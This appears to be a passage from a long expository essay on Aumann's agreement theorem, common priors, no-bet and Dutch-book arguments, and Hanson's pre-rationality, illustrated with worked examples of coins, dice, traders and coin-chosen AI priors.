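*Public and Private Information* (McKelvey and Page, 1990) reports a laboratory test of the theory. Participants received private information and acted on it, then saw a statistic summarising everyone's actions and acted again. Perfect Bayesians who kept repeating this would eventually pool all their information. The participants behaved roughly as the theory predicted, but they pooled only part of what they knew. So people learn from one another's opinions much as Aumann described, though less efficiently.

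### Changing one prior

Now suppose that Bob has a different prior. Ann's is still uniform, but his is Beta(4,1), and both of them know this. Beta priors are a standard family for the bias of a coin. Someone with a Beta(a,b) prior gives heads on the next toss a probability of

(a + heads seen) / (a + b + tosses seen).

The uniform prior is Beta(1,1). Bob's prior gives heads a probability of 4/5 before any tosses, as if he had started with Ann's prior and then seen three heads in a row. As before, Ann tosses heads and Bob tosses tails.

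| Probability of heads next | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Before tossing | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| After their own toss | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| After seeing both tosses | 1/2 | 5/7 |

After their own tosses, Ann and Bob happen to have the same probability. Then they show each other what they saw. Ann learns of a tail and drops to 1/2, while Bob learns of a head and rises to 5/7. Sharing all their evidence has made them disagree.

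Further talk changes neither probability. Ann can calculate Bob's 5/7 from his prior and the two tosses, so she learns nothing when he announces it, and he likewise learns nothing from her 1/2. Their probabilities are common knowledge and still differ, though more tosses would narrow the gap. This does not contradict Aumann's theorem, because the last step of its proof equates two sums, which requires both agents to have the same prior p.

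If Bob had really seen three heads before they met, he could tell Ann about them, and she would move to 5/7 too. Aumann's theorem deals with differences in probabilities that come from information, and assumes that people share a prior. Aumann wrote that reconciling people's probabilities makes sense as a way of exchanging information, but not if their priors differ innately.

He also saw that one could use the theorem to argue against the Harsanyi doctrine. People who respect each other's opinions often disagree openly, so perhaps they don't have a common prior. Aumann did not find this conclusive, because such people may suspect each other of systematic biases, like those the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described.

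### Open disagreement with a common prior

Lederman gives further reasons to doubt that argument. Aumann's proof requires a common prior, but it must also be common knowledge which prior the two people share, that both update by Bayes' rule, that anyone who knows something knows that they know it, and that they update only on truths. Lederman shows that open disagreement is possible if any of these is true but not common knowledge.

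Two people can share a prior and still have common knowledge that their probabilities differ, if it isn't common knowledge that they share the prior. Suppose a die shows 1. Ann learns only which of the pairs 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 contains the number, and Bob learns only whether it is low (1 to 3) or high (4 to 6). Both have a uniform prior. Ann says the probability that the number is even is 1/2, as she would after any roll, and Bob says 1/3. If the number had been high, Bob would have had a different prior, with 5 four times as likely as any other number, and he would again have said 1/3. Both answers are therefore common knowledge. Their shared prior is not, because Bob can't rule out a 3, and after a 3 Ann couldn't rule out a 4, in which case Bob would have had the prior that favors 5.

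It is odd for someone's prior to depend on a die, but Lederman argues that rational people could be unsure which prior is right, for instance if that depends on physical laws they don't know. He also constructs a case in which two people commonly know that they share a prior, but not which one, and openly hold probabilities of 2/3 and 1/2.

A similar example works for updating. Ann learns whether a die roll is low (1–3) or high (4–6), Bob learns whether it is in 1–2 or 3–6, and each states the probability that it is a 1 or a 6. After a 1, Ann says 1/3 and Bob says 1/2, both correctly. But if the roll had been in 3–6, Bob would have mistakenly said 1/2 instead of 1/4. Because he would say 1/2 in either case, Ann learns nothing from his answer about what he saw, even though he made no mistake this time.

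Lederman tests the assumption that people who know something also know that they know it. He imagines Clarisse, who sees a rectangle from too far away to notice small differences in size. The simplest version has six possible rectangles, four of extreme sizes and two in between. Whichever one she sees, half of those she can't rule out are extreme, so she gives an extreme size a probability of 1/2. Walter, who sees nothing, gives it 4/6. The proof fails because the groups of rectangles that Clarisse can't tell apart overlap, so adding them up counts the middle ones more than once. In this version, Clarisse must know things without knowing that she knows them, but Lederman adds two outcomes to show that Walter only has to think this possible.

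The last assumption, about truth, probably fails most often. Suppose Ann is certain that a valve is sound, and she is right, but Bob thinks she would be just as certain if it leaked. He can know exactly how confident she is and still not share her confidence, even though neither of them believes anything false.

Mutual inspection would establish most of what Lederman lists, at least for programs with an explicit prior and update rule. If two such programs read each other's code, and each can see that the other has done so, the prior and the rule become common knowledge. They can also check what each program has access to in its own memory. Inspection cannot show that a sensor was accurate, but both programs can verify that a log contains a warning and update on that fact instead of on the warning itself. Their priors then determine how far they trust the log. Small doubts would not matter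 much, since Cowen and Hanson report that people who are nearly sure of such things must nearly agree.

### Reasoners who make mistakes

So far the agents have calculated perfectly, which no real agent does. *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (Hanson 2003) drops this assumption. Bayesian wannabes have a common prior and want to update correctly, but lack the computing power. In an earlier version in Hanson's thesis, *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*, two people estimate the value of a gold coin. They agree about its height, its radius and the price of gold, but disagree about its value because they use different approximations of π.

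Hanson showed that if wannabes disagree openly about anything, they must also disagree about something like π. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann's estimate of some probability is 10 points above Bob's. By the reasoning in Aumann's proof, the estimates that Ann *should* have made and those that Bob *should* have made have the same average over all the states in which this would be so. Ann's average error must therefore be 10 points higher than Bob's. If each thinks their own average error is zero, Ann must think Bob's estimates are 10 points too low on average, and Bob must disagree.

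But Bob's average error is a fixed number that could in principle be calculated without any private information, so Ann learns nothing about it from a coin toss that only she has seen. Hanson concluded that lasting disagreements are fundamentally about priors or calculations rather than information. The result applies only to agents who agree that they both understand these simple consequences of making errors, which is a demanding condition for most people in an argument.

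Programs that can inspect each other can correct errors in calculation. If Ann's program used a poor approximation of π, Bob's can repeat the calculation with more digits and find the step where the results diverge. For harder problems, this may take more work than the answer justifies. Checking the bent coin calculation takes very little computation, but it does not remove the disagreement, because Bob's arithmetic is correct. If Ann starts from his Beta(4,1) prior and adds the two tosses, she also gets 5/7.

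## Two traders who are offered a bet

Ann and Bob, who had different priors, ended up with probabilities of 1/2 and 5/7 that the bent coin would land heads, so they could bet on it. If Ann sells Bob a ticket for 0.60 that pays 1 if the next toss lands heads, she expects to gain 0.10 and he expects to gain about 0.11. When they had a common prior, they also disagreed briefly, at 2/3 and 1/3, and each might have wanted to bet at even odds. But once Bob offered to back tails, Ann could have worked out that he had seen a tail. She would then have moved to 1/2 and no longer wanted to bet.

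Economists use this contrast to test for common priors. Some also argue that rational agents need a common prior, because an outsider can take money at no risk from agents who lack one.

### Why a willing partner is bad news

In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982), Milgrom and Stokey ask whether a grain trader who gets a private report on the crop should use it to speculate. They assume the traders have already made every deal that suited them all, including insurance against price changes. The only remaining reason to trade is the hope of a good bet, and whoever takes the other side must have the same hope.

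In their example, the price of grain will rise or fall and there are five possible crop reports. Ann and Bob share this prior:

| Report | Price rises | Price falls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Ann can't tell report 1 from 2 or report 3 from 4. Bob can't tell 2 from 3 or 4 from 5. Someone proposes that Bob pay Ann 1 if the price rises and that she pay him 1 if it falls. The report is number 3. Ann knows only that it is 3 or 4, so she thinks the probability of a rise is 2/3. Bob knows only that it is 2 or 3, so he thinks the probability of a fall is 2/3. Both want the bet. Hearing that Bob wants it need not change Ann's mind, because it seems he would also have wanted it after report 4.

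But Ann can think further ahead. After report 5 she would know that a fall was likely, and would refuse to bet. So if Bob sees "4 or 5", Ann will bet with him only if the report is 4, which favours a rise, and he should refuse too. Bob will therefore accept Ann's bet only if the report is 3, when a rise and a fall are equally likely, so her expected gain drops from 1/3 to zero. Bob can reason in the same way from report 1, and if they dislike risk even slightly, neither will bet. Milgrom and Stokey mention that a colleague, Milton Harris, named the result after Groucho Marx, who joked that he wouldn't join any club that would accept him.

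The general proof resembles Aumann's. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann and Bob both want some trade, and let S again be the set of states reachable from the true one. Before either had any information, they could have agreed to make this trade if the true state was in S and to do nothing otherwise. Each expects to gain in each of their own cells inside S, so each would have expected to gain from this agreement. But they had already made every deal that both expected to gain from, so there can be no such trade.

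This calculation uses each trader's own prior, and the priors need not be equal. Milgrom and Stokey require only that the traders agree on how likely each report would be before a rise and before a fall. Ann and Bob agreed in this way about the test of the valve. Suppose their different priors had led them to bet on the valve beforehand, until neither wanted to bet any more. The warning then doubles Ann's odds of a leak from 1:1 to 2:1 and Bob's from 1:4 to 1:2. The price of a ticket on a leak doubles relative to that of a ticket on a sound valve, but the warning gives neither of them a new reason to trade.

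### The no-bet test

An agreeable bet is one in which the payments add up to zero in every state and each party expects to gain in every state, so it is common knowledge that they all expect to gain. In a model with finitely many states, the agents have a common prior exactly when there is no agreeable bet between them. Morris published a proof of this in 1994, and Yossi Feinberg published an independent one in 2000 (Hellman and Pintér, 2024, *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade*).

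A common prior rules out such bets. If Ann expects to gain in each of her cells, then she also expects to gain on average over all of them, weighted by the prior. The same is true of Bob. But if they use the same prior, these two averages must add up to zero, because whatever one trader wins the other loses, so they can't both be positive.

*Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets* (Samet, 1998) gives a short geometrical proof of the other direction. The priors that fit Ann's beliefs are all the mixtures of the posteriors she would have in her different cells. With three states, every probability distribution is a point in a triangle, and Ann's possible priors form a point, a line segment or the whole triangle, as do Bob's. If the two shapes have no point in common, a straight line can separate them. The line corresponds to a list of payments, one for each state, whose expected value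 is positive at every point on Ann's side and negative at every point on Bob's. If Bob makes these payments to Ann, both expect to gain.

Ann and Bob are two traders with no private information left, so each has only one possible prior. Ann gives some event a probability of 0.6 and Bob gives it 0.4, and any number between 0.4 and 0.6 separates them. At even odds, Ann expects to gain 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per unit staked if she bets on the event, and Bob expects the same if he bets against it. Ann learns nothing new from Bob's willingness to bet, so she has no reason to withdraw.

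Like Bonanno and Nehring's ticket about the rain, the test uses only present beliefs. Ann could have sold Bob that ticket for 11.5, and both would have expected to gain.

### Finding the prior or the bet

Hellman's *Countable spaces and common priors* (2013) gives a procedure that takes the agents' present beliefs and returns either a common prior or an agreeable bet. His example has four states, which can again be depths of water in the tank. Ann has her usual gauge, but Bob's light now shows whether the depth is extreme (one or four metres) or in the middle (two or three). The table gives the probability each assigns to a depth when their instrument's reading is consistent with it. It also gives the bet the procedure returns, with payments multiplied by 21 to make them whole numbers.

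| Depth | Ann's probability | Bob's probability | Ann receives from Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 1/8 | 1/2 | −21 |
| 2 metres | 7/8 | 1/4 | 6 |
| 3 metres | 1/5 | 3/4 | −6 |
| 4 metres | 4/5 | 1/2 | 2 |

Suppose Ann and Bob had a common prior. Two metres would then be 7 times as likely as one (from Ann's beliefs), three metres 3 times as likely as two (from Bob's), four metres 4 times as likely as three (from Ann's), and one metre exactly as likely as four (from Bob's). One metre would therefore be 7 × 3 × 4 = 84 times as likely as itself, which is impossible, so they have no common prior.

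The procedure builds the bet by going around the same loop. Ann pays Bob 21 at one metre. She thinks two metres is 7 times as likely, so she would break even with 3 there, and the procedure gives her 6. Bob pays that 6. He thinks three metres is 3 times as likely as two, so he would break even with 2 there, and he gets 6. Ann pays that 6, so she needs 1.5 at four metres to break even, and she gets 2. Bob pays that 2, so he needs 2 at one metre to break even, and he gets Ann's 21. Ann therefore expects to gain 2.6 if her gauge shows the lower half and 0.4 if it shows the upper half. Bob expects to gain 3 in the middle and 9.5 at the extremes.

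If Bob had instead given four metres a probability of 84/85 when the depth was extreme, the numbers around the loop would have multiplied to 1, and the procedure would have returned a common prior with the four depths in the proportions 1, 7, 21 and 84. In larger models, one has to check every loop that does not cross itself and extend the bet to the states outside the loop.

*Common Priors and Markov Chains* (Samet, 1996) gives another test, which doesn't involve bets. One series starts with what Ann expects the depth to be, then what Bob expects her estimate to be, then what Ann expects Bob's estimate of hers to be, and so on. With the beliefs in the table, this series converges to about 3.06 metres, whatever the true depth. The series that starts with Bob's estimate of the depth converges to about 2.61. Samet proved that there is a common prior exactly when, for every quantity, all such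 series converge to the same value.

How hard these tests are to pass depends on whether there are loops. There is no loop with Ann and Bob's original instruments, when Bob had separate lights for one metre and four metres, so any beliefs they might have about the possible depths fit some common prior. Where there are loops, the numbers must multiply to exactly 1, and even the slightest change to one probability can prevent this. Hellman and Samet show in *How Common Are Common Priors?* that beliefs with a common prior are then very rare among all possible beliefs. This is one reason to measure how far beliefs are from having a common prior instead of asking only whether they have one.

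Passing also doesn't show that the agents started from the same prior, since different priors can lead to the same posteriors. Hellman and Pintér give an example in which two people could have bet with each other before they received their information, but not afterwards.

The test is also less reliable with infinitely many states. Hellman shows that two people with a common prior can then both expect to gain from a bet if the possible stakes grow without limit.

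### A sure profit for an outsider

An outsider can also profit from Ann and Bob's disagreement, since Ann gives the event probability 0.6 and Bob gives it 0.4. The outsider sells Ann a ticket for 0.55 that pays 1 if the event happens, and sells Bob one for 0.55 that pays 1 if it does not. Each values their own ticket at 0.60, so each is willing to buy. The outsider collects 1.10, pays out 1 on one of the tickets, and keeps 0.10 whatever happens.

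Many philosophers and statisticians take a sure loss of this kind as proof that a single person is irrational. The statistician Bruno de Finetti showed that a person can avoid it only by betting in line with some consistent set of probabilities. Someone who paid 0.55 for each ticket would be treating the event and its opposite as if their probabilities added to more than 1. Ann and Bob do the same as a pair. If a group open to sure loss is also irrational, rational agents need a common prior.

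Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, developed this idea for games, in which the players are uncertain about each other's moves. They call an outcome jointly coherent if it does not expose the players as a group to a sure loss. One of their examples is the following game, where each cell gives Ann's payoff and then Bob's:

| | Bob: left | Bob: centre | Bob: right |
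|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: top | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| Ann: middle | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| Ann: bottom | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

Ann might play top because she expects Bob to go right. Bob would go right if he expected Ann to play bottom, she would play bottom if she expected him to go left, and he would go left if he expected her to play top. So each move makes sense for a player who expects to outguess the other.

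Nau and McCardle treat a move as a kind of bet. If Ann plays top, she shows that she prefers that row's payoffs to those of either other row, so she should be willing to swap either row's payoffs for the top row's. Suppose an outsider makes both swaps with Ann whenever she avoids the middle, and does the same with Bob whenever he avoids the centre. If they play top and left, Ann loses 12 on her swaps and Bob gains 9, so the outsider keeps 3. The outsider never loses, and gains 3 when both players avoid these moves and 1 when only one does, so middle and centre together are the only jointly coherent outcome.

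Nau and McCardle proved that an outcome is jointly coherent exactly when it can occur in a correlated equilibrium. A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over the players' combined moves such that a player who is told only their own move has no reason to change it. Aumann had reached correlated equilibrium by assuming a common prior. Nau and McCardle derive a weaker version of that assumption, in which the players act *as if* they had a common prior but don't have to state it or even settle which one it is.

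### Whose loss is it?

Ann is coherent. She assigns probability 0.6 to the event and 0.4 to its opposite, so no outsider can be sure of winning money from her alone. She buys her ticket for 0.55 because she thinks it is worth 0.60, and she would do so even if Bob did not exist. Bob is in the same position. Together they are certain to lose 0.10, although neither is certain to lose individually.

Nau and McCardle reach their condition in stages. Each player avoids sure losses, then takes into account that the others do so too, and finally the players avoid every sure loss to the group. Nau and McCardle call the last step "inductive extrapolation", but it seems to be a new requirement. In the earlier stages, players protect only their own money, and Ann is not required to protect the sum of her money and Bob's. *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium* (Nau and McCardle 1991) presents the absence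 of sure profits as a standard of rationality for markets rather than for individuals. That standard is easier to defend, but it leaves Ann free to keep her prior.

Ann and Bob can also do without the outsider, who in effect charges them 0.10 for arranging a bet. If they bet with each other at even odds, each pays the equivalent of 0.50 for the ticket instead of 0.55, and so expects to gain 0.10 instead of 0.05.

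If Ann and Bob dislike risk, betting with each other can remove the outsider's opportunity. Suppose each has 100 and values money by its logarithm, so that an extra unit matters less the more they have. They will stake 20 each at even odds and then stop. Ann now has 120 if the event happens and 80 if it does not. An extra unit is worth less to her if the event happens, which exactly offsets the higher probability she gives it, since 0.6/120 = 0.4/80. The same reasoning applies to Bob, so neither will now pay more than 0.50 for a small ticket on either outcome, and nobody can sell them tickets at 0.55, even though they still believe 0.6 and 0.4.

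When people dislike risk, their bets therefore show an observer only a mixture of their probabilities and the value they put on extra money. Nau calls these mixtures risk-neutral probabilities in *Imprecise Probabilities in Noncooperative Games*. To avoid a sure loss as a group, Ann and Bob must have the same risk-neutral probabilities, which they can achieve by betting, but they can still have different beliefs.

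### When the two traders become one

The argument is much stronger if Ann and Bob plan to merge into one agent with one account. If their successor pays 0.55 for each ticket, it spends 1.10 to receive 1 and bears the loss itself. De Finetti's reasoning about individuals then applies directly, so the successor can't use Ann's probability to buy one ticket and Bob's to buy the other.

But this is only a weak requirement on how the successor bets. Any single probability for the event, even 0.9, would protect it from this sure loss, although both Ann and Bob would think 0.9 a bad choice. Feinberg and Scarsini (2003), in *Rate of Arbitrage and Reconciled Beliefs*, propose a way to choose. They take the highest probability that anyone gives to each state and scale these numbers down until they add up to 1. For Ann and Bob the highest probabilities are both 0.6, so the reconciled probability is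 1/2. The highest probabilities add up to 1.2, and the excess over 1, 0.2, is the most that an outsider could be sure of making per unit promised to the pair. The reconciled belief is the only one under which an outsider could not expect to make more than this by betting against their old beliefs.

The rule can change a probability on which everyone agreed, an awkward consequence that Feinberg and Scarsini point out themselves. Suppose Ann gives three states probabilities of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3, and Bob gives them 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. The rule gives the third state 1/4, although Ann and Bob both gave it 1/3.

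The timing of the change raises another difficulty. Feinberg and Scarsini say that the agents change their beliefs without learning anything, and that neither need have made a mistake. But Hellman and Pintér note that a person who departs from Bayesian updating is open to a sure loss over time. If Ann buys her ticket for 0.55 today, adopts the reconciled 1/2 tomorrow and then sells the ticket back for 0.51, she has lost 0.04 whatever happens. Feinberg and Scarsini avoid this loss by assuming that the agents reconcile their beliefs before anyone trades with them. Ann could also avoid it by keeping her probability at 0.6 and agreeing only that the successor will bet as if the probability were 1/2. She and Bob would then need to agree on the successor's policy, and they could write their own bet into it.

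## Two programs whose priors were chosen by a coin toss

A programmer is building an AI that will predict one toss of a coin, A. To choose the AI's prior, the programmer tosses a different coin, B. If B lands heads, the AI will start with a 0.6 probability that A lands heads, and if B lands tails, it will start with 0.4. The two tosses are independent. B lands heads, so the AI starts at 0.6, and the programmer then tells the AI how its prior was chosen.

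Dai invented this case to make sense of an argument about the origins of priors in Hanson's *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006). The AI researcher Abram Demski discusses a version of the case in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*. When Ann and Bob disagreed about the cubes, they knew that her prior came from buying timber and his from buying concrete, but knowing this did not settle what they should do. Hanson tries to work out what agents should conclude from such knowledge.

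### Pre-agents and pre-priors

In a standard model, where everyone's priors are common knowledge, the AI couldn't ask how easily it might have had a different prior. Hanson solves this by putting the standard model inside a larger one. Each state of the larger model, which he calls a pre-state, combines an ordinary state with a list of which agent gets which prior. The AI's situation has four pre-states, because A can land heads or tails and the AI's prior can be 0.6 or 0.4.

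He then imagines a pre-agent for each agent, at an earlier time before the agent has any beliefs. The pre-agent does not yet know who will get which prior, and its probabilities over the pre-states are the pre-prior. Pre-agents never actually existed, but the pre-prior represents what the actual agent thinks about the process that produced its prior, whether that was genetics, upbringing or a programmer's coin toss. Different agents may have different pre-priors.

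An agent is pre-rational if its prior is what its pre-agent would believe on learning which priors everybody got:

q(E | p) = pᵢ(E)

Here E is any ordinary event, q is the agent's pre-prior, p is the list of priors, and pᵢ is the agent's own prior on that list. The equation has to hold for every list that might have come about, and not just for the actual one. For the programmer's AI, this means that

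q(A heads | B heads) = 0.6

q(A heads | B tails) = 0.4.

If the AI thinks the coins are independent, both left-hand sides equal its overall probability that A lands heads, which can't be both 0.6 and 0.4. The table compares two pre-priors the AI might have. In the first, the coins are independent, and the second is pre-rational.

| | Independent: A heads | Independent: A tails | Pre-rational: A heads | Pre-rational: A tails |
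|---|---|---|---|---|
| B heads, prior 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| B tails, prior 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

With the pre-rational numbers, the two coins land the same way 60 percent of the time. This correlation would make sense if the programmer had rigged B using inside knowledge about A, but the AI knows this did not happen. No pre-prior can make the coins independent, give both results of B nonzero probability, and satisfy the equation.

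An AI that thought B was bound to land heads would escape the problem, since it would have no second condition to satisfy. But an AI that knows the programmer tossed an ordinary coin can't reasonably think so.

### Swapping priors

Now suppose the programmer builds two programs, one for Ann and one for Bob, and tosses a separate coin to choose each one's prior. If both programs are pre-rational, their pre-priors must give A these probabilities of heads:

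| Priors the programs get | Ann's program's pre-prior | Bob's program's pre-prior |
|---|---|---|
| Both get 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Ann's gets 0.6, Bob's gets 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Ann's gets 0.4, Bob's gets 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Both get 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Hanson proves two short theorems, and the column for Ann's program illustrates both. The first is that the agent's own prior always carries information about the event. Heads is more likely in the two rows where Ann's program gets 0.6. The second is that once the agent knows its own prior, nobody else's prior adds any information. As long as Ann's program has 0.6, it makes no difference whether Bob's has 0.6 or 0.4. Bob's prior could help predict A only by helping to predict Ann's prior, as it would if the programmer had used a single toss for both programs.

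A corollary applies to the two middle rows, where the programs' priors are swapped. Ann's program cannot think heads equally likely in both rows, because 0.6 would then have to equal 0.4. In general, if an agent thinks that swapping priors with another agent would not change how likely an event is, the two priors must give that event the same probability. This result uses only one agent's beliefs, so Ann's program can apply it without knowing anything about Bob's pre-prior.

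The programs can't share a pre-prior either. Suppose the coins gave Ann's program 0.6 and Bob's 0.4, as in the second row. In that row, a shared pre-prior would have to give heads a probability of both 0.6 and 0.4. Pre-rational agents with different priors must therefore have different pre-priors, and if they accept that a swap was possible, they must disagree about how their priors came about, which is the "origin dispute" in Hanson's title.

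### Astronomers and siblings

Hanson applies this to two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is open, and so infinite, or closed, and so finite. Suppose Ann gives an open universe a probability of 0.8, Bob gives it 0.2, and both attribute the difference to their priors. Ann then can't believe that, whatever the size of the universe, she and Bob were as likely to have had each other's priors as their own.

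She could be pre-rational if she believed that, before considering who has which prior, an open and a closed universe are equally likely, and that the type of universe affected which prior she got. In an open universe, she would have had an 80 percent chance of getting the prior that favours openness, and in a closed universe, a 20 percent chance. Bob would have got the other prior in each case. Given that she got the prior that favours openness, the probability of an open universe is then 0.8. If Bob is also pre-rational, he must believe something similar about himself. Each of them thinks that the size of the universe somehow influenced who got which prior, in their own favour.

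It is hard to think of a process that could do this. Hanson considers someone who had an equal chance of inheriting a gene for optimism from their mother or a gene for pessimism from their father, and whose sister had the same chances in a separate draw. Under Mendel's rules, people are no more likely to get the optimism gene when optimism is justified, and neither sibling's genes track the truth better than the other's. Anyone who accepts these rules but is more optimistic than their sister because of such a gene is not pre-rational. Hanson allows that a prior could depend on the average genes of the species, since this would not make two people's priors differ.

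Hanson makes a similar argument about upbringing. Children who copy the adults around them end up with different attitudes, but the usual theories of culture give little reason to think that some children are better than others at picking attitudes that match reality. If some children do learn more from the adults they watch, that difference is information and belongs in the information partition, not in the prior. Aumann counted even genes as information, but Hanson argues that the process that gave someone a gene matters, because it usually provides no information about the question at hand.

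A pre-agent has no beliefs about Mendel, of course, because people learn genetics during their lives. Hanson therefore lets both sides of the equation depend on some background information K:

q(E | p, K) = pᵢ(E | K).

All the results still hold, so the astronomers can use everything they now know about genetics and culture when they ask where their priors came from.

### Which prior to adopt

Suppose two pre-rational agents disagree about an event because their priors differ, and each accepts that their priors could have been swapped. Each must then believe that the process that formed its own prior tracks the truth about that event better than the process that formed the other's. If either can't believe this, at least one of them is not pre-rational.

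This does not determine which prior they should adopt. Both programs could be pre-rational if the programmer had given them a prior of 0.5 however the coins landed, but they could also be pre-rational if that prior were 0.9. Their pre-priors would then have to give A a 0.9 probability of heads. *Rationality Requires Common Priors* presents a common prior as the "obvious and easy" way to avoid believing that one's own prior had a special origin, but there are infinitely many common priors.

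In an exchange with Dai, Hanson suggested that if an agent has a reasonable pre-prior that does not fit its prior, it should change the prior to whatever the pre-prior implies. Dai replied that this fails in his own example. Suppose the AI with 0.6 has the first pre-prior in the table, on which the coins are independent and A has a 0.6 probability of heads whatever happens to B. Given that B landed heads, this pre-prior implies 0.6, which the AI already believes. The equation fails only in the row where B lands tails, which is not the AI's situation. If B had landed tails, an AI with 0.4 could have had a pre-prior that implied 0.4 in both rows. Either version of the AI could therefore follow Hanson's advice without changing its prior.

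### A pact between the programs

The 0.6 program may also have no motive to change. Suppose its owner scores forecasts by squared error. Heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, and the penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result. If the program forecasts 0.6, it expects a penalty of

0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

If it forecasts 0.5, the penalty is 0.25 however A lands. This is slightly worse than the penalty it expects, by its own probabilities, from keeping its current forecast. Learning about B does not change this calculation, because B carries no information about A.

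But the 0.6 program expects a program that forecasts 0.4 to do worse still, with a penalty of 0.28. It therefore expects a total penalty of 0.52 if both programs keep their forecasts and 0.50 if both move to 0.5. The 0.4 program calculates the same two totals from its own prior, so if both programs aim to minimize the total, both favor an agreement to forecast 0.5.

| Forecasts | Total penalty the 0.6 program expects | Total penalty the 0.4 program expects |
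|---|---|---|
| One stays at 0.6, the other at 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Both use 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Both use 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both use 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

The saving of 0.02 is certain because the penalties total 0.52 whichever way A lands. The forecasts of 0.6 and 0.4 incur penalties of 0.16 and 0.36 if A lands heads, and 0.36 and 0.16 if it lands tails. As with the tickets that an outsider sold to Ann and Bob, though, only the pair as a whole has an avoidable loss.

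In Dai's original case, there is only one program, and the other would have existed if B had landed tails. Dai suggested that the two versions might still coordinate, borrowing Vladimir Nesov's idea of a trade across possible worlds. The two versions can't communicate, but they are mirror images, so the 0.6 version can reason that if it moved to 0.5, the 0.4 version would do the same. This reasoning works only for 0.5. If the 0.6 version moved to 0.53, for example, its mirror image would move to 0.47. Two programs that could talk might agree on any shared forecast between about 0.46 and 0.54, since both prefer every forecast in that range to keeping their original ones.

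This trade requires the program to care about forecasts in a world it knows did not come about. It also doesn't obviously change what the program believes, since a program that keeps to the pact forecasts 0.5 but can still believe that heads has a probability of 0.6. Dai noticed that under updateless decision theory, on which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything, the two versions would cooperate without changing their priors. He was not sure whether that was enough or whether they also had to become pre-rational.

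The size of the saving also depends on the penalty. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and result, the total would be 1 with or without the pact. In the discussion below *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, one commenter imagined that each person rolls a die for every proposition and takes a tenth of the roll as their prior. The average prior is then 0.35, and the commenter asked why anyone should think 0.35 more accurate than their own prior. Another answered that moving to the average removes the random variation, which lowers expected squared error. The reduction is about 0.03 per proposition, whether the proposition is true or false. It would be just as large if all the propositions were absurd, so it does not show that 0.35 is a reasonable prior.

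### The superstitious lottery winner

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to Hanson with another pair of AIs. In a lottery with three-digit tickets, Rational Riana wins a kit for building an AI. The AI she builds gives every ticket in the next lottery a 1/1000 probability of winning. If the draw had gone differently, Superstitious Sally would have won the kit, and her AI would have shared her belief that her own tickets are lucky and given her next one a probability of 1/10. Riana's AI knows all this. Yudkowsky thought it could rationally regard the AI that Sally would have built as mistaken, and keep its own estimate of 1/1000.

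Squared error doesn't distinguish this case from that of the programmer's coin. If the two AIs both moved to the midpoint, about 1/20, they would reduce their total squared error by about 0.005 whatever the outcome of the lottery. But few people would think that Riana's AI ought to move halfway toward a superstition. It would much prefer that both AIs use 1/1000.

Hanson conceded that Riana's AI is not pre-rational on his definition. Someone who reasonably believes that a crazy programmer would have given them crazy beliefs is not pre-rational either. He explained that he wanted to support a claim about people who are not crazy and commonly believe that none of them is. Others had told him that sane people can reasonably have different priors, and he wanted to rule that out.

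This answer preserves the conclusion about astronomers, but it makes pre-rationality much less plausible as a general requirement. Riana's AI violates pre-rationality and seems to have done nothing wrong. Dai pointed out that we would like a way to conclude that Riana's AI is rational and Sally's is not, and the equation does not provide one. This answer also lets the agents decide who counts as crazy. Each astronomer might consider the other crazy, and Hanson could object only by appealing to something besides pre-rationality.

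Yudkowsky added that if he had been born in the Dark Ages, many of his beliefs would have been less rational, and asked whether this meant he failed to be pre-rational about his date of birth. Dai thought this example was different, because the medieval Yudkowsky might accept that the modern one was better informed, just as people now might defer to their future selves. Sally's AI would not defer to Riana's. The 0.4 program would not defer to the 0.6 program either, but in that case an outsider has no reason to favor either program.

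### Was the creator rational?

Dai took pre-rationality to imply that an agent's creator was rational. A rational programmer who wanted an accurate AI would not choose its prior by an irrelevant coin toss. But evolution is not a rational programmer, and human priors depend partly on a random mixture of genes. Dai expected any AI that people build to inherit some of this randomness from them.

Hanson's condition was meant to take account of information about how an agent was created, so he did not think it had much to do with whether the agent in fact had a rational creator. Demski reads him as saying that people who learn that chance affected their optimism should correct for it by moving towards the average of the species, and that they are pre-rational once they regard the remaining influences on their beliefs as reasonable. On this reading, the randomness of evolution is a reason to make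 the correction, not to reject the condition. Demski finds it intuitive that something is wrong with the AI that keeps its 0.6, even though it breaks no law of probability.

Dai also asked whether agents who should treat their priors as something that happened to them should perhaps treat their utility functions the same way. A utility function does not change when an agent learns something, so all the versions of an agent that might have existed would need the same one. Dai thought this absurd and took it as a reason to doubt pre-rationality. Hanson answered that values can reasonably vary with the agent because they are about the agent, whereas beliefs are about the world and should not vary when only the agent does. Demski has a similar intuition that it is reasonable to average one's beliefs, but not one's values, with someone else's after finding that they differ only by genetic chance.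 The distinction between beliefs and values is harder to draw if, as Dai holds, a prior is partly a measure of what one cares about.

### Can a pre-prior bind an agent that has none?

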